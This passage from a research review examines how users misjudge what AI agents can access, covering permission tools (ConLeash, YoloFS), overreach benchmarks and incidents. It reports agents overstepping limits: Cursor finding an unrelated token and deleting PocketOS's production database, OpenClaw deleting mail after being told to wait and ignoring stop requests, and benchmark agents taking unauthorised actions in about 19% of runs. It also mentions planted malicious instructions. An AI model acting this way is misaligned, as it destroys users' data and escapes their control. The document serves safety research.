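Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, containing 1,435 tool calls. By ConLeash's definition of a boundary, 291 calls crossed one that the user had approved earlier. ConLeash caught 278 of these, Claude Code's automated review caught six, and an "always allow" for the whole tool caught none. Using ConLeash's own definition favours it in this comparison. Automated review looks for dangerous actions, and many crossings may have been harmless. But users would want to know about some of them. In one session, an agent working on one project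 deleted a folder belonging to another, and automated review allowed it.

### YoloFS: seeing what a command did

Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files and concluded that neither users nor agents can reliably tell from a command what it will do. Their system, YoloFS, works in the filesystem, the part of a computer that handles every request to open, change or delete a file, so a script can't avoid it by using a different command.

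YoloFS treats changing a file differently from reading one. A change can be undone, so YoloFS lets the agent make it but keeps the result in a separate store. The agent continues working with the changed version, while the user's real files stay as they were. At the end, the user reviews the changes, and only the user can decide whether to apply them.

Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS can ask the user before a program reads one. Each path has one of five rules: allow, deny, ask, read only, or ask before writing. A file follows the rule of its nearest folder unless it has its own. When a program tries to open something under an "ask" rule, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user its name, the path and the operation. The user can answer once or set a rule for the future. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the request.

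After each command, YoloFS also gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can return to an earlier state. In the build example, the user would refuse the request to read the SSH key. The agent would then see the refusal and the changed files, go back to the state before the build, and try another package.

The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. For example, a code formatter deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and prompted the user in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code detected and reversed the damage in eight tasks, including two of the three that used compiled programs whose source code it couldn't read.

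In the remaining three tasks, Claude saw the changes and accepted them. One installation script had overwritten two configuration files, and Claude judged this "safe and expected for a dependency installation". YoloFS still held the changes back so that a user could reject them, but no user was present. A person who saw the same list might also have assumed that an installer is supposed to change configuration files. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes a missing file easy to spot. A real build can change thousands of files, and nobody has tested whether people would find the important change among them.

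In all 11 tasks, OpenAI's Codex asked for approval to run commands outside its sandbox, which had blocked them. The researchers didn't count these requests as preventing the damage, because the prompts showed the command but not what it would do.

They also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file.

| | Tasks completed | Average requests to the user | Average inside the project |
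|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 |
| GitHub Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 |

Most of the reduction in permission prompts came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user because it could undo the changes. Codex did equally well by letting commands change project files freely, but it didn't hold the changes for review.

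No real users took part in either test. A program answered the prompts in the routine tasks, choosing "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever it could. The results show that YoloFS can reduce the number of prompts, but not that people understand the prompts better or know more about the agent's access afterward. The prompt count also leaves out the final review, which may be the most demanding part of using YoloFS.

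### Informing users or narrowing access

Researchers disagree about how much any of this should depend on the user. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, three of whose authors also worked on ConLeash, argues that people have to take part because only they know what they want. For example, whether an agent can safely delete all the temporary files in a folder depends on how their owner uses them, which even a more capable model can't know unless someone tells it. To address prompt fatigue, the paper proposes designing better prompts, as browser makers did when people ignored their early security warnings.

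The paper also notes that every production system it examined kept people involved in security decisions. That argument is weaker now that Claude Code has made automated review the default. The argument about missing information is better supported, because most out-of-scope actions in the November test of three coding agents broke limits that the agents had no way of knowing.

In *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), Anthropic argues for narrowing what agents can access. Because users approve nearly every permission prompt, Anthropic puts much of its effort into limiting what an agent is "able to do" instead of supervising each action. An agent can't leak a password that never enters its sandbox, whether because of a careless user, a model's mistake or an attacker. Fixed boundaries can also reduce the number of permission prompts, and in Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing cut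 them by 84%.

Narrowing an agent's access can also reduce the gap between belief and access without changing what users believe. The user in the first section's worked example missed four of the eight things an email agent could do, including sending and deleting mail. If the provider removes those two powers, the user misses two of six. The miss rate falls from 50% to 33%, and the weighted rate falls from 75% to 33%. This only works if the user doesn't need the agent to send mail. A user who knew the agent could send mail and wasn't told of the change would now overestimate its access.

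Current systems often can't narrow access this precisely. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, describe access to online services and web pages as all or nothing, so people have to trust agents with more than a task requires. Boundaries can also be too tight. Zhong and colleagues found reports that sandboxes blocked ordinary tests and builds, and that repeated requests to run commands outside the sandbox then led people to turn it off. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a restriction blocks legitimate work and how much it burdens users, as well as how many attacks it stops.

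An agent can still do considerable damage inside a well-chosen boundary. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent can alter any project it has permission to write to and, if it has a network connection, leak whatever it can read. Users also need to know where the boundary is before they can decide what to keep outside it. Willison (2026) praised Anthropic's account of its sandboxes because most such products are so poorly documented that it's hard to know how far to trust them.

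The two approaches can be combined, and Hossain and colleagues tested a version of this. The software behind their approval screens can also block actions automatically. In tests with two small models and planted malicious instructions, blocking reduced the number of runs in which unauthorised actions went ahead from 52 and 58 of 120 to six and seven. With blocking, each model also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. But when the software had incomplete records and blocked all uncertain actions, only 76.7% of harmless runs succeeded.

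Hossain and colleagues suggest sending uncertain cases to the user, with a statement of what evidence is missing. People could then save their attention for decisions that software can't make, but they would depend on the software's account of what happened. The researchers warn that a confident but wrong summary could lead people to approve something harmful, and they haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice such errors.

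## How much mistaken beliefs contribute to agent incidents

Better permission screens can prevent harm only when a false belief about access helped cause it. An agent can also do damage because the model misbehaved, a safeguard failed, or the user knowingly took the risk. Incident reports rarely separate these causes, and most include little about what the user believed beforehand.

### A test for individual incidents

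Two questions help to establish whether a mistaken belief contributed to an incident:

1. Would a user with correct beliefs about the agent's access have acted differently?
2. Would that have prevented the harm?

A user's false belief about what an agent can access contributed to an incident only if the user would have acted differently knowing the truth. In the scenario from Qu and colleagues, coding agents told to tidy a folder deleted the only copy of a live system's credentials. If the user would have copied the file somewhere safe on learning that the agent could delete it, the false belief contributed to the loss. If the user would have left the file where it was anyway, the false belief made no difference.

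The mistaken belief has to be about access. Someone who knew an agent could delete mail but trusted it not to was wrong about its behaviour. The imagined user should know what the agent could do but not what it was about to do, since anyone who knew a deletion was coming would have stopped it.

Even if an incident wouldn't have happened without a user's mistaken belief, the belief needn't be the only cause, and the user needn't be to blame. For example, the harm may have required a false belief, a misbehaving agent and a missing backup, so removing any one of them would have prevented it. Because researchers can attribute the same incident to several causes, the shares for each cause can add up to more than 100%.

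### PocketOS's deleted database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live production database that PocketOS's customers relied on. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was working in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an API token, a string that authorises requests to an online service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task and used it to send a delete command to Railway, the company that hosted the database.

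PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane wrote that "we had no idea" it could also delete production volumes, and that the company would never have stored it if it had known. This is an unusually complete example of unrecognised access because it includes what the token could do, the user's false belief about it, and what the user would have done instead.

Railway agrees that the token had this power but gives a different reason. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, including tokens for a single project and environment. PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create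 one gave it more access than the work required. Companies don't often volunteer such admissions, so this one makes Crane's ignorance more believable.

Crane and Abdelwahab, who disagree about much else, both wrote that the agent found a stored token. Some news reports instead gave the impression that PocketOS had knowingly granted the access, in which case it would have had no false belief to correct. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, PocketOS "allowed" Cursor to work with production-level access, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation wrote that the developer gave the model access to the production environment. These reports are probably right about the agent's actual access but imprecise about what PocketOS intended.

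PocketOS may have been wrong about several things, and correcting each would have had a different effect.

| What PocketOS may not have known | What it could have done | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| The token could delete production volumes | Keep the token off the machine | No deletion, unless the agent found another way |
| Railway offered narrower tokens | Create one for a single project and environment | Uncertain, because a token for the production environment might also have allowed the deletion |
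| Wiping a volume also deleted its backups | Keep a copy with another company | The same deletion, but a faster recovery |
| The agent might break its written rules | Restrict it or watch it more closely | Possibly no deletion |

The first row passes the test, but the only evidence is Crane's own account. Crane wrote it a day after the deletion, had already contacted lawyers, and had a strong motive to blame Railway. Developers also often leave powerful credentials in project folders even when they know what the credentials can do, so someone who learned about the token's power in advance might have meant to remove it but left it there.

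The harm also turned out to be smaller than Crane first thought. On the Saturday, customers were arriving to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of them, and PocketOS was working from a three-month-old backup. By Sunday, Crane reported that Railway had recovered the data. The backups had only appeared to be gone. Railway's chief executive told ABC News that the recovery took 30 minutes once the two were in touch, according to Good Morning America. A correct belief about the token would therefore have prevented a weekend of serious disruption for PocketOS and its customers, rather than a permanent loss.

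Railway has since made the same false belief less dangerous. Tom's Hardware reported that deletions through the API now take effect only after 48 hours, as deletions through Railway's website already did. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer who had lost a volume asked for help in a forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026). A Railway employee replied that the documented 48-hour window covered only deletions made through the website. A customer who assumed it covered every deletion would have been wrong about recovery, even if they knew exactly who or what could delete the volume.

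### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked OpenClaw to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent started deleting anyway. A screenshot described on Willison's blog shows her telling it three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and ended its processes.

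Yue thinks the agent lost her instruction during compaction, when the software compresses the earlier part of a long session because the model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, while the small test inbox she had used for weeks was not. She wasn't certain of this explanation, and wondered whether she had missed a "be proactive" instruction when she earlier removed all the ones she could find from the agent's configuration files.

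Yue evidently knew that the agent could delete her mail. She had connected it to the inbox herself, and telling it to wait would have been pointless if it could only make suggestions. Her belief about access was correct, so the answer to the test's first question is no. She was mistaken about control, because she thought the agent would keep following her instruction, and probably also that a message from her phone would stop it. Fortune (2026) reported that she called it a "rookie mistake".

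The answer changes if the test also covers beliefs about protections. If Yue had known that no mechanism enforced her instruction and that compaction could remove it, she might have kept to the test inbox, looked for a way to connect the real one without permission to delete, or stayed beside the Mac mini, any of which could have prevented or limited the damage. Researchers classifying incidents should therefore record beliefs about access and beliefs about protections separately, because they call for different disclosures. Yue already knew what a perfect list of OpenClaw's permissions would have contained, but a warning that the agent could forget her instruction in a long session might have helped her.

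Accounts of the damage differ. Fortune reported that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, and Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete them. These differences change how serious the incident appears, but not what she believed.

### The reported loss of 48,000 files

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered the post, which has since disappeared. Antipov (2026) noted in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody had independently confirmed the loss.

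The project analysed historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer asked Claude Code to copy the files it needed, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of the 11 repair tasks went smoothly, and the last was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called a mirror. An existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so Claude Code wrote its own script to delete the old mirror first.

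The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links from one folder to another elsewhere on the disk, and these led to the live project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent treated them as ordinary folders. Its script followed them and deleted files in the live project. The script's log listed 55,550 deleted files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old mirror. The script also damaged the project's local Git history, and the developer had no up-to-date copy in a remote repository.

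The test depends on whether the developer knew about the links, and neither Antipov nor InternetUA reports this. The instruction to leave the originals alone suggests that the developer knew Claude Code could change them. Asked about the agent's access in general, with a question such as "Can the agent delete files in the live project?", the developer might well have correctly said yes. But the developer might have confidently said no when asked about a particular route to the harm, such as "Could clearing out the test copy delete files in the live project?"

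If the developer didn't know about the links, the mistaken belief contributed to the incident, because learning about them would probably have led the developer to give a different instruction or make a backup. If the developer had created the links but didn't think of them at the time, a permission screen might have helped only as a reminder.

Reddit users mostly blamed the missing remote copy. A recent backup would have limited the loss whatever the developer believed, but people who think their originals are safe have less reason to make one. The false belief may therefore have contributed to the lack of a backup. Antipov also recommended checking deletion commands before they run, but the developer would have had to notice that an ordinary-looking clean-up script could delete files outside the folder it was meant to clean.

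### What 290 reports of file misuse can show

Three incidents that made the news can't show how often false beliefs contribute, because journalists choose dramatic cases and owners who are willing to talk. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 come from GitHub, where developers report software problems. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

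They then looked for causes in the model, in the user's review of the agent's actions, and in the harness, the software that runs the agent's tools and applies its permission rules.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Share of 290 | Main categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | 58% | Wrong action (130), instructions not followed (56), instructions planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | 75% | Safeguards that failed (147), permission rules that didn't suit the task (130) |
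| User review | 105 | 36% | Automatic approval (80), uninformative prompts (31) |

The three counts total 491, which is 201 more than the number of reports. Each report can add at most two to this excess, so at least 101 reports had causes in more than one place. The categories also overlap, since automatic approval and uninformative prompts total 111 but user review was a cause in only 105 reports.

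The 36% in the last row is a share of all 290 reports, of which only 158 describe confirmed harm. Another 49 demonstrate an attack, and the remaining 83 describe a weakness without showing that it had done any damage. Zhong and colleagues give the causes for all 290 together, so readers can't work out what share of the harmful incidents involved user review. The 36% therefore doesn't measure how many incidents users' mistaken beliefs cause.

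The label also describes how users reviewed actions, not what they believed. In the 80 reports of automatic approval, people had let the agent act without asking. Zhong and colleagues explain that such users accept the risk because the alternative is answering hundreds of prompts in a session. A user who fully understands what the agent can reach and one who wrongly thinks it can still change files only in the project folder would both be counted under automatic approval.

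The 31 reports of uninformative prompts seem more likely to involve mistaken beliefs about access, since these users saw a command but couldn't tell what it would do. However, a user can know that an agent can delete any file on the computer and still not recognise that a particular long command will delete one. Correcting that user's beliefs about access wouldn't have helped, but a prompt that described the command's effects might have.

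The other two rows probably include some false beliefs too. In 77 reports, a restriction on the agent's file tools didn't cover its shell commands. A user who relied on such a restriction thought the agent could reach less than it could. Zhong and colleagues sensibly count this as a failure of the harness, but the user's belief was still false. A security researcher who reported the same flaw after looking for it, however, had no mistaken belief. The 28 reports in which an instruction had dropped out of the agent's context, as Yue thinks hers did, may also include users who mistook an instruction for a limit.

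A user's beliefs can be hard to classify even when the account of an incident is fairly detailed. In one case, a user turned off Cursor's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user knew at first that the agent could delete things. By the time of the loss, they may have accepted the risk or forgotten that the protection was off.

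For these reasons, the number of reports in which a false belief played a part could be higher or lower than 105. Some of the study's other figures are better clues. Zhong and colleagues examined the effects in the 207 reports of confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports where they could identify the effects, 42% involved harm outside the project folder, to system files, the user's other files, or secrets such as passwords. False beliefs seem most likely in this group, because a user who starts an agent in one folder may assume it will stay there.

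Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where this was known. This doesn't show that they had understood the agent's access, because a person can see at once that a drive is empty without having known that the agent could empty it. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user permanently lost some or all of the data. Even if correct beliefs about the agent's access hadn't prevented the deletion, they could have given the user a reason to make a backup.

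Someone could reread the reports and label what each user had believed, but many reports wouldn't include this information. If, for example, 20 of the 158 confirmed incidents involved a false belief about access, 30 clearly didn't, and the other 108 were unclear, the true share could be anywhere from 13% to 81%. This breakdown is invented, but a wide range is likely, because people who report a software fault have little reason to describe what they used to think. People may also be more likely to post about a loss that surprised them, which would make false beliefs look too common, or less likely to post when they feel foolish, which would have the opposite effect.

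### Overreach in tests without a real user

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overreach when there is no real user to hold a false belief. Researchers at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina built its benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. They turned these cases into test tasks and varied them to make 286 in total. Each task has an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions the instruction doesn't authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account.

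The researchers deliberately gave the agent enough access to carry out the unauthorised action, but it could always complete the task without doing so. A language model played the user, replying only when the agent contacted it and refusing any unauthorised action the agent proposed. This simulated user couldn't leave a token in the wrong folder or forget a backup, so its beliefs can't explain anything the agents did.

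Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high reasoning effort (19.1%).

Attacks weren't the main reason either. The researchers compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of pressure on the agent. Agents overreached in 17.6% of runs when an attacker's text pushed them towards the unauthorised action, and in 23.5% when the pressure came from ordinary circumstances.

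Every task in the benchmark behind the 19.2% figure is based on a case in which an agent had already overreached, and puts some pressure on the agent to do so again. Most everyday tasks probably put less pressure on agents, so the figure doesn't estimate how often they overreach in everyday work. Zhang and colleagues' claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they authorised would be true only if the user's tasks resembled those in the benchmark. The figure could also be too low for the benchmark tasks themselves, because the researchers counted only the unauthorised actions they had listed in advance and would have missed any others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, so they can't show what happens in a session as long as Yue's.

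Much of this overreach would not count as an incident. More than a third of it (36.6%) occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy, such as reacting to the user's own proposed code change. Agents apparently were not much more careful when the action was harmful. In 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the action was harmful, they overreached in 17.9% of runs with harm and 20.8% without, not a significant difference.

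Agents that consulted the simulated user before finishing overreached in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Zhang and colleagues didn't control which agents asked, so part of the difference may be because agents asked more often in runs where they were already cautious. Real users would also be less reliable, since the simulated user always refused unauthorised actions, while the people in Yan's experiment approved many.

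Agent overreach is another explanation for harm, but it can combine with users' false beliefs in the same incident. The PocketOS deletion happened only because an agent went looking for a token and the token's owner didn't know how powerful it was. AuthorizationBench shows what agents do with open access, but it can't show how often better-informed users would have closed that access beforehand. If they often would have, correcting their beliefs could prevent a lot of harm even if the agents behaved no better.

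### The attributable fraction

To estimate the share of incidents that correct beliefs would prevent, researchers need to compare many users, including those who had no incident. A suitable measure is the attributable fraction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how much of a disease would disappear without a particular cause.

Let p be the share of users with a mistaken belief. Let RR be their relative risk, which is their risk of an incident divided by the risk among users with correct beliefs. Then

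attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1))

If users with correct beliefs have a risk of r, users with the mistaken belief have a risk of RR × r, and the average risk among all users is r × (1 + p(RR − 1)). If everyone had correct beliefs, the average would fall to r. The formula gives that fall as a share of the original average.

Suppose that 40% of users have the mistaken belief and that it doubles their risk. The table applies these invented values to 1,000 users.

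| | Users | Risk of an incident | Incidents | Incidents if all beliefs were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | 400 | 10% | 40 | 20 |
| Correct belief | 600 | 5% | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 7% | 70 | 50 |

Correcting everyone's beliefs would prevent 20 of the 70 incidents, or about 29%. Mistaken users had 40 incidents, but half of those would have happened anyway, so counting all 40 would double the true figure. The calculation doesn't show which 20 incidents were preventable, because that would require applying the counterfactual test to each one.

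The result is very sensitive to the two inputs.

| Share of users with the mistaken belief | Risk 1.5 times as high | Risk twice as high | Risk five times as high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 9% | 29% |
| 40% | 17% | 29% | 62% |
| 80% | 29% | 44% | 76% |

The same 29% can come from a common mistake that adds little risk or a rare one that adds a lot. A company would want to know which, because it might warn only the few people affected by a rare, dangerous mistake, but change the default settings for everyone if the mistake is common.

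The formula is valid only if the false belief causes the extra risk. Suppose instead that 500 people use a powerful agent, which has a 10% risk of an incident whatever they believe, and 500 use a limited agent with a 2% risk. Because the powerful agent has more access to overlook, suppose 60% of its users have a mistaken belief, compared with 20% of the limited agent's users. Then 400 of the 1,000 users (40%) are mistaken, and they have 32 incidents (8%). The 600 users with correct beliefs have 28 (4.7%). The apparent relative risk is 1.7, so the formula gives an attributable fraction of 22%. But correcting everyone's beliefs would prevent no incidents, because the risk depends only on which agent they use.

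The formula can also underestimate how much mistaken beliefs contribute. Experienced developers may understand what agents can access better than most people do, but also run them with fewer restrictions and on more valuable systems. If so, well-informed users could have more incidents than users with mistaken beliefs, and the formula would produce a negative number even if every false belief did some harm.

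### The missing data

No published study supplies either input for AI agents. Here, p is the share of agent users who are wrong about whether the agent has a particular power, such as deleting files outside the project, and it could differ greatly between powers and between products. Balash and colleagues' survey of Google account holders doesn't provide this figure, because it measured how well people remembered linking ordinary apps.

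The relative risk is even harder to obtain. Researchers would need to know what people believed before anything went wrong, because victims learn from an incident what the agent can do. Crane now knows exactly what that token allowed, so it is too late to measure what Crane believed beforehand. Researchers would also need to know what each agent could reach at the time, how much people used it, and how many people had the same false belief without harm. Public reports leave out nearly all of that last group.

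Relative risk can also change quickly. When Railway introduced a 48-hour delay, a customer's ignorance about a token immediately became much less dangerous, though the customer knew no more than before. An estimate from the spring of 2026 could be wrong for the same product by the summer.

Companies that make agents have some of the necessary records. Anthropic's study of flagged sessions rated the severity of any harm and whether the user had asked for the action, but it does not cover what users thought Claude Code could access. Incident databases also lack this information. The entry on Yue in the AI Incident Database names the people and systems involved and mentions her instruction, but it has no field for what she thought the agent could do or what would stop it. An editor created the entry almost four months after the event. Yue had explained herself in public within hours, but most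 people who lose files to an agent leave no such record.

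## How to design a study that compares belief with actual access

No published study measures how much harm mistaken beliefs about agents cause, but researchers have already tried most of the methods such a study would need.

| Study | Standard for the truth about access | Were beliefs about access tested? | Setting | What the results can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt and colleagues | Android's permission rules | Yes | Permission labels online, and people's own apps in a laboratory study | Whether wrong beliefs led to harm |
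| Lin and colleagues | Recorded data use by popular apps | Yes, but only for data the apps used | Store pages viewed online | How often people imagine access an app lacks |
| Wijesekera and colleagues | A week's log of permission use | Yes | Everyday use of lent phones | Beliefs about access that apps never used |
| Balash and colleagues | Google's list of linked apps | Partly: memory of granting access, and awareness of it | People's own accounts | What people thought each app could do |
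| Michael and Roesner | Their own trials of five agents | No, since no users took part | Real products | What users believe |
| Salerno and colleagues | None | No, only self-rated understanding | Practitioners describing their own work | Whether anyone's understanding was right |
| Pochampally and colleagues | Access the researchers had set up | Only through open comments | A real agent with invented data | How many people held a particular false belief |
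| *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* | A list of the data each tool needs | No, only beliefs about what a task needed | Imagined requests | What people thought the assistant could reach |
| Yan's experiment | The script of the simulation | No, only decisions | A simulated day | What people thought the assistant could do before it asked |
| Anthropic's tester study | A dangerous command placed in one prompt | No, only decisions | Real software in a test environment | Whether testers knew the agent could run the command |
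| Zhong and colleagues | Public reports of misused files | No | Real incidents | What users believed beforehand |

Researchers who studied phones and accounts did best at checking users' beliefs against records, while most of those who studied agents looked at opinions or decisions. A better study would recruit people who already use a particular agent, check what it can access on their machines and accounts, and follow them for several months. It could have four steps.

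### Step 1: List what the agent can access

Researchers need to list separately for each participant what the agent can access, because two people with the same agent may have linked different accounts, left different passwords in their folders and clicked "always allow" on different requests.

Public documentation is a useful start but leaves gaps. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) described 30 widely used agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* using public information, without testing them. They found no information for 227 of 1,350 entries, and when they asked the developers for corrections, only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. They marked a feature "None" if they confirmed it was absent and "None found" if they had no information. An access list needs the same distinction. If researchers can't establish whether an agent can do something, they should mark it as unknown and leave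 it out of the scoring.

The researchers then have to inspect and test each source of access.

| Source of access | What to record | A safe test |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | The OAuth scopes granted | Send a message from a test account to an address the researchers own |
| Files | Folders the agent can read or change | Put a harmless marker file outside the project and try to open it |
| Stored credentials | The service each one unlocks and what it permits, but never the credential itself | Look up its permissions, and try them only on a duplicate account |
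| Tools | What each tool can do, and whether the agent asks first | Run the tool on invented data |
| Subagents | The tools, files and rules each one inherits | Repeat the other tests through a subagent |
| Standing rules | Every "always allow" choice | Try the allowed action on a harmless target outside the original task |

Standing rules are easy to forget because users create them in passing. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* warns that "always allow" strategies "silently widen the trusted surface".

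The tests matter because a product's own display can be wrong. Yan's collection of incidents includes a user of OpenAI's Codex who had set a filter to hide certain environment variables (settings that programs can read, often including passwords), but a saved snapshot restored them. A controlled comparison showed that the snapshot feature was the cause, because a deliberately excluded test variable reappeared when the feature was on and stayed hidden when it was off. Researchers can copy this method safely because leaking a made-up variable harms nobody. In another case, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions for three days while the tool's diagnostic reported no problem.

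Researchers should run the tests directly in the agent's environment as well as through the agent, because an agent may decline to open a marker file on one occasion even though it has access to it. They should test destructive actions only on a copy of the environment with the same settings and invented data. Results on the copy may still differ from those on the original, as they did with Summer Yue's small test inbox.

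### Why the list will be incomplete

An agent can often use one kind of access to get another. At PocketOS, the agent could read a file containing a token that let it delete the company's database. Someone might list the file as accessible without noticing that it also gave access to the database. A command can also give an agent further access by running a script, as in Zhong and colleagues' example, where a build reached the user's SSH key.

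Researchers can look for indirect routes to access by listing everything the agent can reach directly, checking what each item unlocks, adding that to the list and repeating. They will rarely be able to check every route. With 20 tools, there are 380 possible sequences of two different tools and 6,840 of three, and if one of the tools runs programs, the possibilities have no clear limit. Researchers also can't test some routes without permission. If a participant's folder contains the password to a client's server, for example, the client would have to agree before researchers tried it.

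A list of confirmed access gives only a lower limit on actual access. A miss rate based on the list is valid for the items on it, but leaves out indirect access that users may be least likely to know about. False alarms are harder to score, because a user who says the agent can delete the company's website may have thought of a route the researchers missed. Researchers should count an answer as a false alarm only if they have good evidence that every route they can identify is blocked. They should also decide in advance how many steps of an indirect route to follow, and report separate miss rates for direct and indirect access.

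### Step 2: Ask users what they believe

The interview or questionnaire should start with an open request, such as "Describe everything your agent could read, change or do if it used all the access it has now". Any checklist should come later so that it doesn't suggest answers to participants. Windl and colleagues used this order in their study of connected devices, where people rated their concern about each company or device only in a second round.

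Users then answer specific yes-or-no questions, such as "Can your agent delete files outside the project folder without asking you?" They rate their confidence in each answer from 50%, a guess, to 100%. If a group gives 200 answers with 90% confidence, about 180 should be right. The ratings also separate a user who has no idea whether the agent can send mail from one who is certain it can't and so has less reason to check.

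Some items must be plausible things that the agent can't do. Felt and colleagues designed their questions to include one completely wrong option and one that tested finer understanding, such as adding calendar events when the permission only allowed reading them. If an agent can save drafts but can't send them, sending would make a good false item.

Each item should cover a single outcome, because all-or-nothing scoring hides partial knowledge. In the second version of Felt and colleagues' question about text messages, reading sent messages and reading received messages were both correct answers. Nobody got the whole question right, although people ticked about half of the correct options on average.

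The study should also include people who have never thought about permissions. Salerno and colleagues ended their survey early for anyone who hadn't noticed an agent asking for permission. That made sense for questions about how people handle requests, but a study of beliefs that did the same would lose some of the people most likely to be wrong.

### How the questions alert people

Asking users what an agent can access can change what the study is trying to measure. A user who has never wondered whether an agent can delete backups may start to worry when a researcher asks, and then look up the answer, make another backup or disconnect an account.

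*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* opened its study with privacy questions to make participants more cautious, an effect that earlier research had found to last throughout a study. Windl and colleagues cite an experiment in which people became less willing to share data about their bodies after reflecting on what it could reveal.

Felt and colleagues tried to avoid the effect in their laboratory study. They advertised, under the name of a researcher with no online presence, for people to discuss how they "choose and use Android applications". The interviewers introduced themselves as computer science students and didn't mention security research until the end. Researchers who inspect people's accounts must disclose more, because participants need to know what they are agreeing to. The researchers can still describe the subject broadly, as how people work with AI agents,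 without saying that they expect participants to be wrong.

In a long questionnaire, users should finish every belief question before they get any feedback, because feedback on one question could give away the answer to a later one. Lin and colleagues asked people whether they expected an app to use their location, told them that it did, and then asked why. Giving feedback partway through was harmless there because each task covered one app and one kind of data.

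Researchers can also measure whether asking people about their beliefs changes their behaviour. They could randomly assign some participants to skip the first set of belief questions, then compare the two groups' later behaviour. If people who answered the questions revoke twice as many permissions as people who didn't, the questions themselves are working as a disclosure. The group that skips the questions should be fairly small because it provides no data on earlier beliefs.

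### Step 3: Randomise the disclosures

After the first questions, the researchers randomly assign participants to different ways of learning about their agent's access. One group could see only the product's existing screens, another a plain list of what the agent can do on their machine, and a third a demonstration in which the agent opens a marker file outside the project. The agent's actual access must be the same in every group, or the researchers would be testing narrower permissions as well as better information. Assigning people only after the tedious set-up also makes the kind of imbalance that weakened Yan's experiment less likely.

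Researchers should measure beliefs immediately after participants see the disclosure and again about four weeks later, using different items of similar difficulty the second time. Participants shouldn't be able to look back at the disclosure while answering. Lin and colleagues covered their privacy screen with grey rectangles after the first reading and timed how long people kept it uncovered with the mouse. This measures reading time well, but a memory test requires removing the screen completely.

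Participants also need real work to do. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) tested an interface for overseeing coding agents. Participants spent 15 minutes on each of three tasks and then about 20 minutes on a comprehension test, during which they could inspect what was already there but couldn't give the agent new instructions. The researchers removed the group labels from the answers before scoring them. Participants' open-ended descriptions of an agent's access also need to be scored without group labels, because a scorer who knows which participants saw the new disclosure might mark them more generously.

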